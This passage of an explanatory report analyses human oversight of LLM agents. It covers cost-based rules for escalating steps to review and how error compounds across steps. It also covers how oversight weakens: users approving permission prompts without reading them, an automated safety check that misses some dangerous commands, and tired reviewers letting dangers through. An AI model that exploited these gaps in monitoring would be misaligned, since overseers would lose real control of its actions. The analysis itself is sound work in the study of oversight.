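*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run, and its visible result came much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents seldom acted on it. A language model did the tracing. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often agents repair their mistakes.

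Lin and colleagues have evidence on this from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. Their agent, which ran on Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded in 51% of all runs but in only 10% of those with an error. In 60% of the runs with an error, it got back to a position as close to the goal as before, but it usually still failed to complete the task. Harder tasks probably cause both more errors and more failures, so the errors may not explain the whole difference in success rates.

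### Why step probabilities don't multiply

If steps succeed or fail independently, an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has slightly less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, because $0.99^{69}$ is just under one half. The steps may not be independent, even if the probabilities for individual steps are accurate.

Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task whose outcome depends on one toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each step has a 50% chance of success, and so does the whole task. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, each step still has a 50% chance, but the task always fails. Someone who gives each step 50% is perfectly calibrated in both versions, but multiplying those estimates gives the whole task a 25% chance, when the true chance is 50% in the first version and 0%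 in the second.

For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the exact result is

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. In the coin example $\rho$ is 1 in the first version and −1 in the second. With more steps, the range of possible results widens. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time give a product of 59%, but the true chance that all five succeed could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

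Multiplying step probabilities is valid if each one is the probability that a step succeeds *given that all earlier steps succeeded*. In purchasing, this can differ a lot from the step's overall success rate. Suppose that after creating an order item, staff record a goods receipt 60% of the time and change the price 40% of the time. The next step is certain after a receipt, but after a price change the most likely step is right only 30% of the time. An agent that always predicts the most likely step gets both steps right in 60% of cases. Multiplying the overall accuracies of the two steps, 60% and 72%, gives 43%. This is too low because the 72% includes the difficult steps after price changes, which a case reaches only if the first prediction was wrong.

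Pal and Bhattacharya's predictions of safe completion have this problem. For each recorded case, they multiply the top probabilities at the steps where the agent acts, count escalated steps as certain, and average the results. At 2.0 bits, this predicts a safe completion rate of 40.4%, but the actual rate is 49.6%. They explain the gap in much the same way, saying that a case that stays on the usual route tends to remain predictable.

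The 40.4% prediction is too low even though the step probabilities behind it are too high. Reducing each one to match the realised step accuracy would lower the prediction to roughly 33%. Dependence between steps therefore probably accounts for about 16 points, which the overestimated step probabilities partly offset. In a workflow with weaker dependence, the case-level prediction could instead be too high.

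Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in the ALFWorld runs. They counted a step as right if it didn't lengthen the remaining route to the goal, which the simulator's planner calculates. Multiplying the accuracies of the first 20 steps, as if the steps were independent, gives a 49.0% chance of no mistakes, but 62.2% of runs actually had none. Over 50 steps, the figures were 13.9% and 27.4%.

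Part of this dependence came from differences between tasks. The correlation between a step's success and an error-free run up to that point was 0.079 across all games, but 0.035 among repeated runs of the same game. The correlation also varied greatly with the definition of a correct step, rising to 0.395 when a step had to make progress to count as correct. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear correlation without this requirement but a similarly positive one with it.

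In a companion experiment, Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions, and dependence was close to zero in three of the four conditions. In the one condition with measurable dependence, multiplying the model's stated confidences overestimated the chance of getting the whole chain right. Compounded overconfidence contributed 47 points to that error, and dependence only about 5.

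A company with enough finished test cases can count how many succeeded from start to finish instead of multiplying across steps. It should report the results separately for short and long cases, with the number of cases in each group. In the procurement log, only about one case in a hundred has more than 24 events, so a test on 1,000 cases would contain only about ten that long.

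## Oversight burden and the cost of each threshold

A strict gate costs money in reviews, and a loose one costs money in mistakes. Pal and Bhattacharya put both costs into one formula. Let $c_A$ be the cost of a step that the agent takes alone, $c_H$ the cost of a step with human review, and $\lambda$ the loss from each mistake the agent makes alone. Write $T$ for the number of decisions in a case and $D(s)$ for the average number of times a case visits state $s$. As before, $G(s)$ is 1 if the gate escalates and 0 if the agent acts. The expected cost per case is

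$$C_\lambda = c_A\,\mathbb{E}[T] + (c_H - c_A)\sum_s D(s)\,G(s) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{unreviewed mistakes}].$$

The first term is the agent's cost for every decision, the second is the extra cost of each review, and the third is the cost of mistakes that no reviewer saw.

### The cheapest rule for one state

An agent that always takes the most likely action is wrong with probability $1 - m(s)$. A visit to state $s$ therefore costs $c_A + \lambda(1 - m(s))$ if the agent acts and $c_H$ if a human reviews the step. The total is a sum over states, so we can pick the cheaper option for each state separately. Escalation is cheaper when

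$$\lambda\,(1 - m(s)) > c_H - c_A.$$

Suppose an unaided step costs €0.10, a reviewed step €5 and a mistake €20. Review is then cheaper on average when the chance of a mistake exceeds 4.9/20, or 24.5%, which means when the top probability is below 0.755. At a top probability of 0.9, acting without review costs €2.10 on average, so the agent should go ahead. At 0.6, it costs €8.10, so the agent should ask. If a mistake costs €100, the cut-off rises to 0.951. If a mistake costs less than €4.90, acting without review is always cheaper.

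This is the reject rule that Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. Such a system declines when the probability of its most likely class falls below $1 - t$, where $t$ is the extra cost of declining divided by the extra cost of an error. Here $t$ is 0.245.

The rule does not use entropy. At the prices above, the agent should act when its top action has a probability above 0.755 and ask when that probability is lower. With 42 possible actions, the earlier bounds on the miss rate imply that the top probability is always above 0.755 when entropy is below 0.80 bits, and always lower when entropy is above 2.12 bits. Between those values, two states with the same entropy can need opposite decisions. The thresholds of 1.5 and 2.0 bits both fall in that range. A threshold of 2.25 bits lets the agent act in states between 2.12 and 2.25 bits, where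 a review would certainly have been cheaper.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The rule minimizes cost only if $m(s)$ is accurate, the reviewer never makes mistakes, and a review does not affect the rest of the case.

On the held-out purchasing cases, the top probabilities overstated the agent's accuracy by 3.4 points on average. A company could allow for this by raising the cut-off from 0.755 to about 0.79. Leaving the cut-off unchanged would lose little, because a wrong decision about whether to ask costs only $\lambda$ times the distance between the true probability and the cut-off. An error of 3.4 points therefore costs at most €0.68 per step. But if a model assigns 98% probability to actions that are right 60% of the time, letting it act costs €3.10 more per step than a review would.

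Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer decides wrongly with probability $r$, a reviewed step costs $c_H + \lambda r$, and escalation pays when

$$\lambda\,(1 - m(s) - r) > c_H - c_A.$$

If the human answers wrongly 10% of the time, the cut-off falls from 0.755 to 0.655. The agent should then act alone more often, because asking is less reliable.

This formula suits a reviewer who works out the right action for herself. Many reviewers only approve or reject what the agent proposes, and their main failing is to let its mistakes through. Suppose such a reviewer catches a share $k$ of the mistakes and never rejects a correct action. Escalation then pays when

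$$k\,\lambda\,(1 - m(s)) > c_H - c_A.$$

Even when the agent is certain to make a mistake, a review at the prices above saves money only if the reviewer catches more than 24.5% of mistakes. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If reviewers catch mistakes at that rate, the gate should never escalate at these prices, however uncertain the agent is. If a mistake costs €100 instead, the gate should escalate only when the top probability is below 0.64.

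A review can also change later steps. If a mistake at one step leads to two more reviews later, it costs €20 plus twice €4.90, or €29.80, and the cut-off rises to 0.836. If a later check would catch and undo the mistake anyway, the loss is smaller and there is less reason to ask now. The general rule is to compare the expected cost of the rest of the case with and without the review. The difference is the intervention advantage, which Lin and colleagues recommend estimating. The top probability is an adequate substitute for this estimate when mistakes don't affect later steps.

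### Learning to defer

The reviewer's error rate $r$ also varies from state to state. Suppose the agent is right 60% of the time in each of two states, and the reviewer is a clerk. In the first state she can phone the supplier and is right 95% of the time. In the second she has no more information than the agent and is right 65% of the time. Asking her prevents €7 of expected loss in the first state and €1 in the second. If asking costs an extra €4.90, it is worthwhile only in the first state.

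Learning-to-defer methods learn this comparison from data. For each input, the program estimates the agent's expected loss and the human's, and hands the decision to the human when the human's loss plus the cost of review is lower. It can train the agent at the same time, so that the agent improves most on the cases it will keep. The training data must contain human decisions and an independent record of which were right, but the purchasing log contains only the decisions. If every staff decision counts as correct, the human error rate is zero by definition, and the program cannot learn when staff need help themselves.

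*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) notes that most of this research treats the human's skill as constant. One exception is FALCON, a method that models experts who tire as they work. Another method, DeCCaF, keeps each expert's error rate constant but limits how many cases each can take.

In Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, the human makes the comparison instead of the program. They model a person who watches a robot and may take over at any moment. The person compares the value of the action she would take herself with the value of what she expects the robot to do, and intervenes with probability

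$$\Phi\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big),$$

where $Q$ is the value of an action, $\hat\pi$ is her belief about the robot's behaviour, $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If her own action is worth 10, she expects 6 from the robot and the effort is 3, she steps in 84% of the time. If the effort rises to 5, she does so only 16% of the time.

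So when the supervisor does not intervene, it suggests that the robot's behaviour was good enough. Korkmaz and Bıyık train the robot on the moments without interventions as well as those with them. With the same number of interventions, it beat robots trained with existing methods in two of four simulated tasks and tied with the best of them in the other two. The simulated humans intervened according to the same model that the training assumes, so those tests favour the method. For a purchasing agent, the inference also requires somebody to be watching, because the record of an approval does not show whether the clerk agreed with the request or never read it.

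### What entropy could still be used for

If all mistakes cost the same, the top probability ranks states correctly for review even when $\lambda$ is unknown and the cut-off can't be calculated. Not knowing the cost of a mistake is therefore not a good reason to use entropy. Suppose a gate reviews a state where the agent is right 80% of the time and passes an equally common one where it is right 60% of the time. Reviewing the second state instead of the first would prevent more mistakes with the same number of reviews, whatever a mistake costs.

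The argument for entropy is stronger when mistakes differ in cost. Suppose staff pay an invoice 80% of the time and block it 20% of the time, and a wrong payment costs €500 while a wrong block costs €10. Paying has an expected loss of €100 and blocking one of €8, so the agent should not pay, even though paying is the most likely action. A €5 review is still worthwhile because it costs less than the expected loss from blocking. If nobody knows these costs, neither measure gives the right answer. Entropy at least depends on the whole distribution, so a designer might use it as a rough precaution until somebody has estimated the costs.

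Entropy may also help to predict how long a review takes. If a reviewer has to consider each plausible action, the review cost $c_H$ grows with the number of actions. Suppose a review costs €4 plus €1 for each effective option. If the most likely action has probability 0.6 and there is one alternative, the review costs about €6, which is less than the €8.10 cost of letting the agent act. If there are eight small alternatives instead, the review costs €8.50, so the agent should act. The higher entropy weakens the case for escalation here, and a rule that escalates above 2 bits would wrongly let the agent act in the first case and wrongly ask for review in the second.

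Entropy may be most useful for finding procedures to redesign. Pal and Bhattacharya suggest their audit can show where redesigning the workflow would be most valuable. If staff have taken a dozen different actions after the same event, a manager may want a written rule or another field on the form, even if one of those actions is fairly dominant. She can rank states by their entropy multiplied by the number of cases that reach them. Redesigning takes one decision per state, instead of a review of every case that reaches it.

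### What the procurement thresholds cost

In the held-out test of the purchasing agent, lowering the entropy threshold from 2.25 to 2.0 bits added 36 reviews and 4.4 safely completed cases per 100 cases, or about 8 reviews per additional safe case. Lowering it from 2.0 to 1.5 bits added another 76 reviews and 6.0 safe cases per 100, or about 13 reviews per additional safe case. Each review adds €4.90 in cost, so an additional safe case costs about €40 in the first step and €62 in the second.

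If the whole log produced reviews at the same rates as the held-out cases, its 251,734 cases would need about 570,000 reviews at a threshold of 2.0 bits. At six minutes per review, that would occupy roughly 33 full-time employees for a year, assuming each works 1,700 hours. A threshold of 1.5 bits would require about 45 employees.

We can also put the results into the cost formula. Held-out cases average 5.53 decisions, and the published accuracy figures give the number of unreviewed mismatches with the log. With the same prices for steps and reviews, the cost per case is:

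| Gate | Reviews per case | Unreviewed mismatches per case | Cost if a mismatch costs €5 | €10 | €20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 1.40 | €16.85 | €23.83 | €37.80 |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 1.19 | €17.56 | €23.49 | €35.35 |
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 0.79 | €19.31 | €23.28 | €31.20 |
| Review every step | 5.53 | 0 | €27.64 | €27.64 | €27.64 |

At €20 per mismatch, reviewing every step is cheaper than using any of the three thresholds, because the agent matches the log on only 61% to 68% of the steps it takes alone, and acting without review breaks even at 75.5%. At €10, the three thresholds cost nearly the same. At €5, the loosest threshold is the cheapest.

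Many mismatches are harmless, so the average mismatch could cost far less than €20. The last row also depends on reviewers making no mistakes. If they were wrong on 10% of the steps they handled and each mistake cost €20, full review would cost €38.70 and the 1.5-bit gate would cost €37.24.

Pal and Bhattacharya don't test a gate that uses the top probability directly. If the probabilities were accurate and the reviewers reliable, such a gate could not cost more than full review, because the agent would act alone only when that was cheaper than review. The saving on this log is unknown, but it could be calculated from the same frequencies.

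### Why most alarms can be false

When mistakes are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for the automated check that replaces permission prompts in its coding agent. A fast first filter flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary commands and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage then reconsidered whatever the filter had flagged, which lowered the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. (The miss rates come from only 52 real cases.) If we assume a frequency of dangerous commands, we can work out how many alarms would be false:

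| Dangerous commands per 10,000 | First filter: true alarms | First filter: false alarms | Both stages: true alarms | Both stages: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 849 | 8 | 40 |
| 100 | 93 | 842 | 83 | 40 |

If ten of 10,000 commands are dangerous, a person would see about 90 harmless commands for each dangerous one with the first stage alone. The second stage reduces this to five, so five out of six alarms are still false.

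The entropy of an agent's actions is a much weaker signal. In the household simulation, 36% of steps were bad, and if a gate stopped the 15% of steps with the highest entropy, nearly two thirds of those it stopped would be bad. If the signal separated good and bad steps equally well for an agent that made only one bad step in a hundred, only about 3% of the steps stopped at the same entropy threshold would be bad. Finding one mistake would take 32 reviews and cost about €156, even if the reviewer caught every mistake she saw. Improving the agent therefore makes the gate less efficient unless the organisation raises the threshold.

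False alarms take up the reviewer's time and also change what she expects. If the last thirty requests were harmless, she has good reason to expect that the next one will be too.

### How often people read what they approve

In its account of the automated check, Anthropic says that users accept 93% of permission prompts, but its August 2026 figure is 97%. The company gives too little detail to tell whether the approval rate has risen or the measurement has changed. It also reports in the August article that 62% of users have either told the program to stop asking about shell commands or used the mode that skips permissions, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode.

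People who stop approving each step may still be paying attention. In Anthropic's February data, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching for problems, which works only if they can see a problem in time to intervene.

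Surveys suggest that many approvals are careless. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 107 others about permission requests, allowing more than one answer. Among those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Carelessness is probably more common than they reported, since people tend to overrate their own care. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

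Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to do this as the rest (61% compared with 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to review approval requests less closely. So did those who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, for six of the seven types of action.

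These are self-reports from volunteers, but the pattern casts doubt on plans to let an agent take more actions without asking and rely on people to check the remaining requests more closely. In the same survey, 57% of respondents wanted the agent to pause when instructions were unclear, which gives some support for asking at ambiguous points. However, 63% found at least five of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding, so the burden of a review includes more than the time it takes.

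Earlier human-factors research, which Wu and colleagues cite, found that people pay less attention to warnings as they are repeated, and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. A clerk who answers an agent's questions between her own tasks faces both problems.

The wording of a request can make a careful review impossible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files. The collection contains only incidents, so we can't use it to estimate how often approval without reading turns out fine. The findings still suggest that a purchasing agent should ask "Pay €9,000 to this supplier now, or wait for the delivery?"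 instead of displaying a transaction code and an approve button, so that the reviewer has to choose between two actions and can't click "approve" out of habit.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same planted commands that the testers mostly approved, and its performance didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Willison, a software blogger, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the check still missed 11%. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems. A company could use a program to check for known dangers and save human attention for questions that need judgment. The entropy gate's questions would then compete with fewer other requests.

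### When more reviews make the system less safe

Turan models what happens when each request makes the next review less reliable. The dataset contains 125 actions by coding agents, weighted towards difficult cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It escalates actions whose scores reach a threshold.

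The reviewer is simulated. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance that this reviewer stops a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\,\ell - C)\big),$$

where $C$ is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. (Here $r$ measures reliability, not the error rate.) With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, 60% reliable by the 45th and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards. If the guard escalates all 125 actions, nearly half of them reach a reviewer who misses four dangers in five.

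Turan tried different thresholds and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard let them pass or because the tired reviewer did:

| Capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Missed if everything escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore peaked below full escalation at every capacity. Turan says this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The actions' risk scores came from a real guard, but no human reviewed the actions. The labels are also debatable. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the most cautious called 45.

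The result also depends on the guard being able to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. In this model, even an exhausted reviewer stops 20% of the dangers she sees, while actions the guard lets through get no review. If the guard chose which actions to escalate at random, escalating everything would therefore catch the most dangers. Escalating selectively helps only if the actions let through are safer than average, so an organisation with a weak uncertainty signal has less to gain from it.

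The share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped fell from about 17% to 5%, which is the closest thing here to a real fatigue curve. The decline matches the direction of Turan's model but starts far below 100%. Clerks who are actually responsible for the invoices would presumably start higher, but nobody has measured how quickly they would tire.

Reviewer fatigue could reverse the cost ranking of the purchasing thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that each mistake costs €20 and that reviewers are wrong on 5% of escalated steps at the workload of the 2.25-bit gate but on 20% at the workload of the 1.5-bit gate. The 2.25-bit gate would then cost €39.70 per case and the 1.5-bit gate €43.28, whereas with perfect reviewers the 1.5-bit gate was €6.60 cheaper. To check whether fatigue has this effect, a company could plant a few known mistakes among the escalated steps at each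 workload and count how many its reviewers catch.
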